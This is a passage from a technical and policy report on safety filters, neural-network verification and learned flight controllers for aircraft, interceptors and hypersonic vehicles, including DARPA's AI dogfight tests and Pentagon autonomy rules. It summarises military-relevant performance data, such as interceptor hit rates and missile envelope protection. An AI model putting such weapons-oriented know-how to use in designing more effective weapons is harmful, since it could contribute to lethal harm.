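| Pendulum | filter alone | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | filter and penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | filter alone | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | filter alone | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |

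Hamilton and colleagues found that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter. Within a single set-up, the random start determined which of the ten policies became dependent. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely.

A success rate can also hide the problem. With the switching filter that used a safe set computed in advance, policies trained with the filter alone still docked in 83 per cent of two-dimensional tests after the filter was removed, but they broke a limit about 155 times in an average run of 230 steps. Policies trained with the penalty docked in 89 per cent of tests and broke a limit about once in 703 steps. When the corrected action was recorded as the learner's own, none of the policies ever docked in this test.

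Across all the experiments, training with no filter and a penalty for violations was the most reliable method. A filter with a penalty came second, and often did better with PPO. SAC hardly ever learned to dock under any arrangement, which the paper attributes partly to rewards designed for PPO. The paper concludes that, in general, a well-designed reward matters more than keeping training free of violations. This weakens the case for using a filter during training if the policy trains only in a simulator.

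Hamilton and colleagues also re-ran earlier studies from the original code. When they made the comparisons fair, almost all of the reported advantages of safe RL disappeared. The US Department of Defense and the Air Force Research Laboratory supported the work.

More recent experiments have found the same dependence. In *CBF-RL* (2025), simulated robots trained with only a barrier filter did well while the filter was on and much worse once it was off. Robots trained with both the filter and a reward for safe behaviour still reached their goals with the filter off.

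Others have concluded that the filter should stay on. Oh and colleagues proved that a policy trained in a filtered environment can eventually do as well as the best policy that respects the limits, but only if the filter allows that best policy. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the same filter runs in training and in use, and the policy learns tactics that avoid triggering it. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy that didn't experience the filter's corrections in training earned less reward with the filter on, and may also have been slightly less safe.

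The dependence that worried Hamilton and colleagues is a fault if someone intends to remove the filter or if the filter might fail. It matters much less for a vehicle that always flies with a working filter.

### A shield for hypersonic flight

A hypersonic vehicle flies at more than five times the speed of sound, where small changes in its orientation can overheat or overload it. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies a shield to a simulated hypersonic vehicle with an air-breathing engine. The shield is meant to keep the vehicle within limits on air pressure, structural load, heating and speed.

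The method applies the cart calculation on a larger scale. It divides the possible flight conditions into cells, deletes those that lead inevitably to a broken limit, and repeats until there are no more to delete. The learner then picks only from actions that lead to the remaining cells. The published simulation was a single run, with no other method for comparison. The vehicle started outside its preferred flight conditions, returned to them and broke none of the limits.

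Strictly, the paper's guarantee covers the grid and not the vehicle. The calculation tests each action at one representative point in a cell, but the vehicle could be anywhere in that cell, including near an edge where the same action would break a limit. The training procedure also includes a reset for runs that break a hard limit, which a complete guarantee would make unnecessary. Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty about the vehicle's behaviour to future work.

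The paper states no weapons purpose, though its survey of related research cites others' work on RL for interception and for assigning weapons to targets in hypersonic strikes. The study shares a control problem with weapons, since a hypersonic cruise missile has to stay within the same kinds of limits as an experimental aircraft.

### When the model is wrong

Every filter so far predicts what the vehicle will do next, and the prediction can be wrong. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet and the cart brakes at only 2.5 m/s², so it now needs 20 m to stop. The shield still uses a stopping distance of 10 m, so it lets the cart coast when the wall is 25 m away, which leaves 15 m. The cart then brakes as hard as it can but hits the wall at 5 m/s, even though the shield has worked as designed.

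The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues describe guarantees safety only while the world behaves as its rough model allows. Their game therefore counts the controller as having won if the world does something the model ruled out. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that safety guarantees lapse when a vehicle departs significantly from its model.

A hypersonic glide vehicle is a demanding test because engineers can't predict its aerodynamics exactly. A rocket carries it up, and it then glides through the atmosphere at high speed. It is best known as a weapon. *Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) simulates one designed at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The controller is adaptive, meaning it corrects its estimates of the vehicle's behaviour during flight, and it doesn't use RL. The filter limits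 the angle between the vehicle and the oncoming air, which limits the load on the structure and helps keep the vehicle at a suitable height.

The researchers commanded the vehicle to go past its limit and compared five arrangements. With an accurate model, the vehicle exceeded the limit when it had no filter. It also did so when the software only capped commands at the limit, because the vehicle overshot before settling. A standard barrier filter kept it within the limit. When the model was wrong, the vehicle exceeded the limit even with the standard filter, though by less than with the first two arrangements.

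Adding a fixed safety margin solved that problem but permanently kept the vehicle well short of its limit. The fifth arrangement sets the margin from the measured gap between how the vehicle behaves and how the controller expects it to behave. The vehicle stayed back from the limit at first and moved up to it as the gap closed. In a second test, which simulated damage in mid-flight, the vehicle stayed within its permitted height band only with this filter.

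These are only simulations. The proof for the fifth arrangement assumes that the unknown quantities lie within known ranges, so it would not cover damage more severe than those ranges allow for.

Autenrieb and colleagues also declare no weapons purpose, but their work has a closer military connection than Rastgoftar's study. Their sources for the vehicle's design and flight behaviour include papers from a German defence and security research conference, one of them about simulating missile flight. Boeing and the US Air Force Research Laboratory supported one of the authors.

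Other work handles model error in similar ways. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) subtracts a margin from the predicted value of h before checking the barrier condition. If the model's error is no larger than the margin, the real vehicle also meets the condition. However, a large enough margin can leave the filter with no permitted action. An earlier study of the DLR vehicle, *Sensor-Based Safety-Critical Control Using an Incremental Control Barrier Function Formulation* (2024), bases its filter more on sensor measurements and less on a detailed model.

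### Sensor error and too much caution

Sensors also introduce errors. If the cart's sensor reads 25 m when the wall is 19 m away, the shield allows another second of coasting. That leaves 9 m, but the cart needs 10 m to stop.

A shield can guard against errors by assuming the worst case. If the sensor can be wrong by 6 m, the shield should allow coasting only when the reading is at least 26 m. But then a cart that is 25 m from the wall, with an accurate reading, has to brake unnecessarily. If the shield assumes the worst about braking, sensors and floor conditions all at once, the cart will move through the warehouse very slowly.

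*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) found this trade-off among existing filters. In simulated obstacle courses, the older methods were either safe but slow, or efficient but prone to collisions. The paper's method learns how much to correct for state estimation error. It did well on both safety and efficiency in simulation, and also ran on real hardware. However, a learned correction brings back some of the original difficulty, because it may be wrong in conditions unlike those it learned from.

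An overly cautious filter slows a delivery drone somewhat, but a missile kept too far inside its structural limits can't turn as sharply and is more likely to miss. Weapon designers therefore have their own reason to want filters that are less cautious but still reliable, which are the goal of much civil research.

### Papers that declare a military use

*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes a safety filter for a missile. The filter enforces limits on structural and aerodynamic load, which the paper converts into limits on the missile's angle to the air. It changes the command that goes into the flight controller rather than the controller's output, because overriding the output would alter the behaviour that the designers had counted on. Autenrieb and colleagues placed their filter in the same position.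 The control problems in the two papers are hard to tell apart, and the main difference is that only this one calls its vehicle a missile.

*MSMAR-RL* (Zhao, Zhao and Li, 2025) is explicitly about air combat between drones. One policy chases an opponent, and a second takes over to avoid hitting obstacles or leaving the permitted area. A neural network chooses between them by estimating whether the drone will be in danger several steps later. This is run-time assurance with learned parts throughout, including the monitor and the backup, which engineers would normally want to verify. The paper reports no constraint violations in simulation and offers a theory to explain why. But the theory assumes the network's danger estimates are correct, so "zero-constraint-violation" is safer to read as a test result than as a guarantee.

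The limits in both papers protect the weapon or the drone, while the remaining case protects an aircraft from someone else's weapon. That case is also unusual in using RL to produce the barrier function itself.

For the cart, h was a short formula. Nobody can write one down for an aircraft with a missile behind it, because the danger depends on what both will do next. *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (2024) summarises earlier work by the same group, which used RL to learn h in simulation instead. The agent was trained to evade a single missile until it could estimate how far the missile would miss if the aircraft flew the best possible escape. Subtracting the smallest miss distance that the pilot or operator will accept gives a value that behaves like h. It is positive while an acceptable escape is still possible, and it falls towards zero as the aircraft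 stays in danger.

The follow-up extends the estimates to several missiles at once and shows the operator the risk of each option as advice, leaving the choice to the operator. According to the paper, the lowest-risk option is often to ignore the mission entirely, while ignoring the risk could lead to heavy losses. The tool is meant to help the operator balance the mission against the risk. The limit protects the aircraft, but a better estimate would also let the operator continue the mission for longer before turning away. How much the operator should trust the tool depends on how closely the simulated missiles resemble real ones, and the model leaves out electronic warfare and decoys.

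## Verified neural controllers and the certification of weapons

A safety filter corrects a policy's actions during flight. Engineers can also try to prove before flight that the policy will behave as required over a stated range of conditions. A policy with such a proof is called a verified controller. In weapons programmes, "verification" usually means a mix of inspection, simulation and testing, so a weapon may be called "verified" even if no part of it has been proved to behave as required.

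### Proving something about a neural network

Testing always leaves untested inputs between the tested ones. Verification software instead checks a range of inputs at once, trying to prove that every output has a stated property. It proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or gives no answer in the time allowed.

Suppose a warehouse cart should stop 2 m from a wall. Its neural network reads the distance d in metres and sets the speed in metres per second. The network has two ReLU neurons, a common type that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first neuron applies this rule to d − 2 and the second to d − 4. The speed is the first result minus the second. The property to prove is that the cart never exceeds 3 m/s when it is between 2 and 6 m from the wall.

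The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Over the whole range, the first neuron gives between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2. The highest speed these figures allow is 4 − 0 = 4 m/s, which is over the limit, so verification fails. The cart can't go that fast, because the first neuron reaches 4 only at 6 m, where the second is at 2. The method overestimates the speed because it treats the two neurons as unrelated.

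Splitting the range into pieces reduces the error.

| Distance from wall | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 m | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 4 m/s |
| 2 to 4 m | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 m/s |
| 4 to 5 m | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 m/s |
| 5 to 6 m | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 m/s |

None of the three smaller pieces allows more than 3 m/s, which proves the property for every distance from 2 to 6 m. If the limit were 1.5 m/s, the software could return d = 5 as a counterexample, because the cart moves at 2 m/s there.

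The cart's true top speed is 2 m/s, but this method can never prove that, because beyond 4 m a piece w metres wide always gives an upper bound of 2 + w. Algebra gives the exact value: both neurons are active beyond 4 m, so the speed there is (d − 2) − (d − 4) = 2. Every ReLU network divides its inputs into regions like this, each with its own simple formula, and checking them all gives a definite answer. However, there can be too many regions to check. Two neurons have at most four combinations of active and inactive, while 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore combine bounds with splitting, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

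### From collision avoidance to a yearly contest

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers built an experimental version that replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. It receives five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five options: turning gently or sharply to the left or right, or doing nothing.

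In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked these networks with a tool called Reluplex. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks would never advise doing nothing when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. When the other aircraft was well separated in height, one network was supposed to advise either doing nothing or continuing a gentle left turn, but Reluplex found inputs for which it advised something else. Some individual checks took more than a day.

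These proofs concern the advice, but whether the two aircraft miss each other also depends on how quickly the first one turns and what the second one does.

ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark, and later tools can prove or disprove most of the same properties in seconds or minutes. The field now holds a yearly contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final tests. Shared file formats for networks and properties let different tools attempt the same problem. The contest is a good measure of how well the tools check given properties, but people still have to choose the right properties to check.

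### Including the vehicle in the proof

Proving that the cart stops before the wall requires a model of the cart as well as the proof that it never exceeds 2 m/s. Suppose the cart reaches each commanded speed instantly and holds it for one second. Starting from 6 m, it moves to 4 m and then to 2 m, where the network commands a speed of zero.

To prove that this works from every starting point, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a number that keeps falling until the system reaches its goal, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. One such function for the cart is d − 2, which falls by 2 every second when the cart is beyond 4 m and straight to zero from 4 m or closer. The cart therefore reaches its stopping point from anywhere in the range and never overshoots.

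Finding a Lyapunov function for a drone is much harder. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, trained one neural network to control the vehicle and another to act as the Lyapunov function. Their verifier either certified the pair or produced counterexamples, which they could use to improve both networks. The method worked for a pendulum and for quadrotors in two and three dimensions, and the learned controllers outperformed a standard linear one.

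Existing policies are harder to certify because they were not trained with a proof in mind. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) makes the stability condition easier to meet by allowing the Lyapunov function's value to rise at some steps, provided it falls on average over several.

Stability is also a narrower property than safety. A delivery drone that always settles on its pad is stable even if it flies through a crowd on the way.

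A proof about the cart, like a shield's guarantee, holds only while the model is accurate. If the distance readings arrive one second late, the network still receives a reading of 4 m when the cart is 2 m from the wall. It commands 2 m/s, and the cart reaches the wall a second later, even though the network stayed within its proven speed limit throughout.

### What the Pentagon requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. Its testing rules cover both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

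The directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation that it suits its purpose. Developers must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, tests must show that the AI is as robust as its design requirements specify. Changes made after the first round of operational testing require new checks that critical safety features still work.

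None of this requires a mathematical proof. The directive calls for the department's best available methods, with automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. The evidence could include a proof, a large number of simulated flights, or both.

Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms using new data. This requirement complicates the use of proofs, because retraining changes the network and a proof about the old network doesn't carry over to the new one. Engineers would have to rerun the verifier after each retraining, which could delay an urgent correction if the check takes days.

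Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", accounts for risks to non-targets, and keeps engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

The senior review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which include missiles that home in on a target an operator has chosen. It also exempts some supervised defensive systems that attack equipment rather than people, such as those protecting a crewed ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Many interceptors would therefore never go through the senior review, although the rules on testing and legal review would still apply.

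The directive also calls for an acceptable level of risk rather than the lowest possible one. According to its definition of failure, a weapon could achieve the lowest risk by never engaging any target. Bagci and colleagues took a similar view of strike planners that stood down unnecessarily.

These rules may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an updated directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. It was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing and verifying national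 security AI within 120 days. In Congress, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports an early step, but the panel's approval does not make the rules law.

### A learned flight controller for interceptors

*Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, November 2026) compared three flight controllers for an interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it. All three used the same conventional guidance law, so the comparison covers only how well each carried out steering commands.

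The standard controller uses the same design as most interceptors of this type today. The learned controller replaces that design entirely with an RL policy that adapts during flight. The hybrid keeps the standard design but lets a learned policy adjust its settings in flight. The interceptor had to stay within a structural load limit, and passing within 25 cm of the target counted as a hit.

All three hit every time in ideal conditions against a target that did not try to evade. Their results differed when Gaudet combined an evading target, a distorted view of it and uncertain aerodynamics. The table shows the results as the aerodynamic uncertainty increased, with 5,000 simulated engagements for each entry.

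| Aerodynamic uncertainty | Result | Standard | Hybrid | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Hits | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Low | Load limit broken | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium | Hits | 66% | 77% | 93% |
| Medium | Load limit broken | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| High | Hits | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| High | Load limit broken | 3.4% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

The learned controller hit more often and broke the limit less often, so there was no trade-off between the two here. It kept its lead in a wider range of starting conditions and against two kinds of evasion that were not in its training. It hit 92 and 70 per cent of the time against these evasions, compared with 58 and 42 per cent for the standard controller. The hybrid was less consistent, hitting 54 per cent of the time against the first, slightly less than the standard controller.

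Gaudet calculates that about 2.5 interceptors with the standard controller would match one with the learned controller at the lowest uncertainty. If each standard interceptor misses 30 per cent of the time, the chance that n of them all miss is 0.3ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 2.5. This assumes the misses are independent, but interceptors fired at the same target could easily fail for the same reason, and then extra ones would help less.

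With 5,000 runs per entry, chance alone would move the 95 per cent figure by less than a percentage point. The larger uncertainty is whether the simulator resembles a real engagement. For instance, it gave all three controllers the target's exact relative velocity, which a real interceptor has to estimate. By the same arithmetic as for the 59 clean flights, even 5,000 runs without a broken limit would support only the claim that a controller breaks a limit in fewer than about one run in 1,700.

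The paper names no funder, though it cites a controlled report from a hypersonics research consortium.

### The argument about certification

A learned controller that performs better still needs approval, and the usual objection is that nobody can prove it is stable. Gaudet replies that nobody has proved this for the standard controller either. Engineers check its stability with a linear model, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. Real aerodynamics don't follow that rule, particularly at hypersonic speeds, so an interceptor can pass the linear checks and still be unstable in some flight conditions. The true aerodynamics may also differ considerably from the simulated ones. A larger safety margin would help but would reduce performance. In practice, engineers run many simulations before any flight test, and they can do the same for a learned controller.

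This criticism of a double standard is fair, but it isn't evidence that the learned controller is ready. The standard design has been in service for a long time, so engineers have been able to compare their simulations with real flights and learn which warning signs matter. For a new learned controller, they have to rely more on the simulations.

Gaudet also mentions recent work on certifying the stability of such policies, and cites a 2026 article by Scorsoglio, D'Ambrosio and Furfaro in the *Journal of Guidance, Control, and Dynamics*. The reference has the placeholder "[Article Title]" instead of a title, and Gaudet doesn't describe the article's method, assumptions or results. The citation alone gives no reason to think that anyone has certified this interceptor's controller.

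The hybrid offers a more practical route, because designers could restrict the learned policy to settings that pass the existing linear checks and then follow a certification procedure much like today's. Gaudet presents this as a possibility but gives no results for a hybrid restricted in this way. Tighter restrictions would probably reduce the hybrid's advantage, which was already the smaller one. Passing the linear checks also would not guarantee stability, because a controller that is stable at each fixed setting can become unstable when its settings change quickly, as they do under the learned policy.

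### From "proved" to "fit to field"

A proof that a learned interceptor controller is stable and always stays within its load limit would be useful, but it would settle only a small part of what the Pentagon's reviewers have to decide.

An interceptor can stay within its load limit and still miss. When Gaudet distorted its view of the target most severely, the learned controller hit only 27 per cent of the time, although the share of runs that broke the limit rounded to zero. A proof that the controller obeys the limit would have ruled out almost none of those misses.

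The proof would also hold only for the conditions it covered. NSPM-11 defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. No proof over a fixed range of conditions can show that, so meeting the White House's goal will always require other evidence too.

Target identification is harder to verify. Proving that image-recognition software never mistakes an ambulance for a military truck would require a mathematical definition of every possible picture of an ambulance, in any weather, from any angle and with any damage, and nobody knows how to write one. Verification tools can check something much narrower, such as whether slightly changing the brightness of the pixels in one photograph could change the label. A proof that it can't covers only that photograph and near-copies of it, not the same ambulance seen from another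 angle.

Whether a weapon is acceptable depends partly on factors outside its software. The Department of Defense counts a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if its operators use tactics that make it likely that only the intended targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. An identical missile launched carelessly might hit a civilian bus, and no analysis of the missile's neural networks could distinguish the two cases.

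Just Security gives a more difficult example. A commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if they attacked unlawfully. Proofs about the drones' flight control can't settle either question.

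Reviewers must also judge whether operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. The United States says the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. That may be sensible policy, but verification requires a precisely stated property. The directive's limits on time and area are much better suited to proof because deadlines and map boundaries are easy to express as formulas.

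CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon adopted that view, more of its reviews would deal directly with target selection, where proofs are currently least useful.

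## Flight tests of learned pilots in fighter aircraft

Gaudet tested interceptor controllers only in simulation, but learned controllers have flown real fighter jets. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the main programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), in 2019. In four years, ACE went from simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft) to a live one against a human pilot. Officials have described how they kept the flights safe but have published much less about how the software learned or how well it fought.

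### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA started with a contest in a simulator. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and a set of practice opponents (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to major defence contractors, had less than a year to develop software pilots, or agents.

The weakest practice opponents flew straight and level, better ones followed scripts, and the best used RL with self-play. In self-play, an agent fights earlier versions of itself. When it wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the pool of opponents, so the opponents improve as the agent does. A mixed pool also keeps the agent from learning to beat only one opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn against rewarding manoeuvres that experts consider good, because this often encourages unintended behaviour.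 They preferred to start the agent on easy tasks and gradually make them harder.

In August 2020 the winning agent in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, built by a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager acknowledged that this was a "limited environment". The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat, according to Aviation Today (2020). It won by shooting head-on, a difficult tactic that fighter pilots don't typically use, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered one of the losing teams.

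ACE's agents kept beating human pilots in simulation, but the simulations did not limit the load on the aircraft's structure. The developers added those limits before live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Without them, a simulated jet may turn harder than a real one could withstand, so the agents would probably have done worse in the air than their earlier wins suggest.

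### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Researchers also used it for the barrier functions in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL) flew their agents in it over several days in December 2022, with simulated opponents and weapons. The ACE programme had planned to test the agents on small drones first, but skipping that phase saved a year or more. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations, without saying what they were.

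In September 2023, an agent flying the X-62A fought the first live dogfight against a human pilot, who flew an ordinary F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks. According to official figures in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

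Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting on a briefing by officials, gives slightly different figures of 21 flights before the dogfights began and a speed of Mach 2, or at least 1,300 miles per hour. Both speeds more plausibly describe how fast the aircraft approached each other than how fast either one flew. At 1,200 miles per hour, they would close a gap of 2,000 feet in just over a second, leaving a human very little time to react.

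An agent beat a pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but the results of the dogfights in the air are classified, so the public does not know whether any agent has won one. Hefron told reporters that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing, according to DailyAI's *DARPA tested an AI-piloted F-16 jet in human vs AI dogfight*.

### What kept the flights within limits

Safety pilots on board the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The agents also had to follow the training rules that human pilots follow in practice combat, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, citing DARPA, reports no violations.

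The agents controlled the aircraft through software called ADOM. Johns Hopkins APL, which built ADOM, says it implemented training rules and safety protocols and supplied simulated weapons. APL staff monitored the rules in software while preparing for the Secretary of the Air Force's flight on 2 May 2024.

These statements don't specify which safe RL methods, if any, the programme used.

| Subject | What officials state | What remains uncertain |
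|---|---|---|
| Learning | Agents taught themselves in "billions" of simulations and received rewards | Whether every developer relied on RL, and which algorithms they used |
| Structural limits | Developers added them before live flights | Whether they used a penalty, a cost budget or a safety filter |
| Training rules | APL implemented and monitored them in software | Whether the software corrected the agents' commands or only detected violations |
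| Human control | A safety pilot could disengage the AI | Whether the jet's automatic safety cut-offs ever did so first |

The uncertainty about the training rules matters most because, if ADOM corrected unsafe commands, a record with no violations would be evidence about the combined system rather than the agents alone. Hamilton and colleagues found that some policies that behaved well with a filter behaved badly when it was removed.

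The record is also short. By the same arithmetic as for the 59 clean delivery flights, 21 flights without the safety pilot stepping in would support only the claim that the pilot steps in on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. Even that assumes all 21 flights tested the same system, but the team kept changing the software.

### Analysing the hazards of a learned pilot

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) is the published analysis that best shows how engineers approach such a flight, though it covers a simpler, hypothetical test called Have Leash. In that test, a neural network trained with RL would fly a "wingman" aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot and a test engineer on board.

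The analysis starts with losses that the people responsible would find unacceptable:

- death or injury
- damage to property on the ground
- damage to the aircraft
- the consequences of entering prohibited airspace
- failure to achieve the mission's goals

It then lists six hazards that could lead to these losses. The aircraft could fly too close to something, lose control, leave its permitted airspace, manoeuvre too violently, lose its recorded data or fail to carry out the planned test.

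The neural network proposes a command, and a safety filter makes the smallest change needed to avoid a collision and stay inside the permitted airspace. A control selector then passes the result to the aircraft. Separately, an envelope monitor tracks quantities such as speed and structural load, and hands control to the safety pilot if any goes out of range. The pilot can also take over at any time.

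An "unsafe control action" is a command that a person or system gives in the wrong situation, fails to give when needed, gives too early or too late, or gives for the wrong length of time. For each, Hobbs and colleagues look for a possible cause and write a requirement to address it. The table shows some of their results.

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a dangerous manoeuvre | Training ignored the safety limits | Train with penalties, a filter or both |
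| The filter passes on an unsafe command | It received a faulty position report | Check whether inputs are plausible, and alert the pilot if not |
| The filter passes on an unsafe command | It sends a speed in feet per second when the selector expects knots | Use the units and format the selector expects |
| The filter corrects the command too late | Its calculation takes too long | Finish within part of the time available |
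| The filter gives no safe command | Someone switched it back on when the aircraft was already breaking a limit | Check for violations and warn the crew before they switch it on |
| The pilot takes over too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the other aircraft | End the test if either lasts too long |
| The pilot takes over too early and spoils the test | The pilot doesn't know the filter's limits well | Explain the limits before every flight |

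The mismatch between feet per second and knots shows why engineers study the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. The aircraft would fly at the wrong speed even if the filter calculated the right speed and the selector carried out exactly what it received, and a proof about the neural network wouldn't reveal the error.

Faulty position reports are harder to deal with, because the network and the filter use the same reports. If a report puts the lead aircraft in the wrong place, the network may steer towards it and the filter may not correct the course. One defence is for the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view out of the window.

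The filter doesn't address some risks, such as the wingman flying into the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues would train the network to avoid that air, but they rely on the safety pilot to watch for it.

Seven of the 16 requirements for the signal from the filter to the control selector involve alerting the crew or having the pilot watch or be ready to take over. An uncrewed combat aircraft would need another way to do those jobs. A remote operator could do some of them, but only while the radio link worked.

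The analysis also assumes daylight, clear weather, a lead aircraft that flies predictably and no adversary. In a dogfight, the other pilot tries to be unpredictable. Several requirements end by calling for a contingency plan that still has to be written. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early research and leave open how often the filter may miss a danger or step in unnecessarily. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped fund the work.

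### From one research jet to the VENOM fleet

The X-62A is one of a kind, but in July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying one of the ordinary F-16s converted under a programme called VENOM. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control. The announcement doesn't give the number of flights, the results or the method used to train the agent.

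VENOM gives the Air Force more test aircraft, and these are closer to the jets in service. The next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use them to test several agents in fights beyond visual range. Its eventual aim is for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. A safety pilot can't see the opponent in those fights, so the crew will depend more on the same sensors as the agent. James Valpiani, then the DARPA manager in charge, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in such combat.

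### Was the aim trust or dogfighting?

Officials said the X-62A tests were mainly about learning to trust AI in flight. Kohler quotes Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, as saying that "dogfighting was the problem to solve" so that testers could start testing autonomous AI in the air. Gray said every lesson would apply to any task given to an autonomous system.

The programme's design partly supports this. ACE put test pilots in training jets fitted with sensors that measured their physical responses, to estimate whether they trusted an agent to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. A team interested only in winning would have had less reason to measure trust. Some lessons also apply to civil aircraft, such as how to update an agent quickly and hand control back to a pilot.

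DARPA announced in 2020 that ACE would aim to "automate air-to-air combat" and to build human trust in AI. The second aim served the first, as fighter pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they were satisfied that the aircraft were safe and trustworthy, a warning that Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed to Mark Kelly, the former head of Air Combat Command. AIR's incoming manager now speaks of creating "dominant autonomy" for combat beyond visual range.

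Gray's description is therefore fair for the X-62A tests but misleading for the programme as a whole. Even if pilots come to trust an agent, that trust may not be justified. Sensors can show whether a pilot is relaxed, but judging whether the pilot is right to trust the agent requires evidence about failures, and the public record contains little more than statements that none occurred.

### The July 2026 missile launch

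The wingmen Kelly had in mind are called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. One of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert on 10 July 2026, a date given in the U.S. Air Force photo caption *Test phase* (2026). The target was "digital", so it existed only as data.

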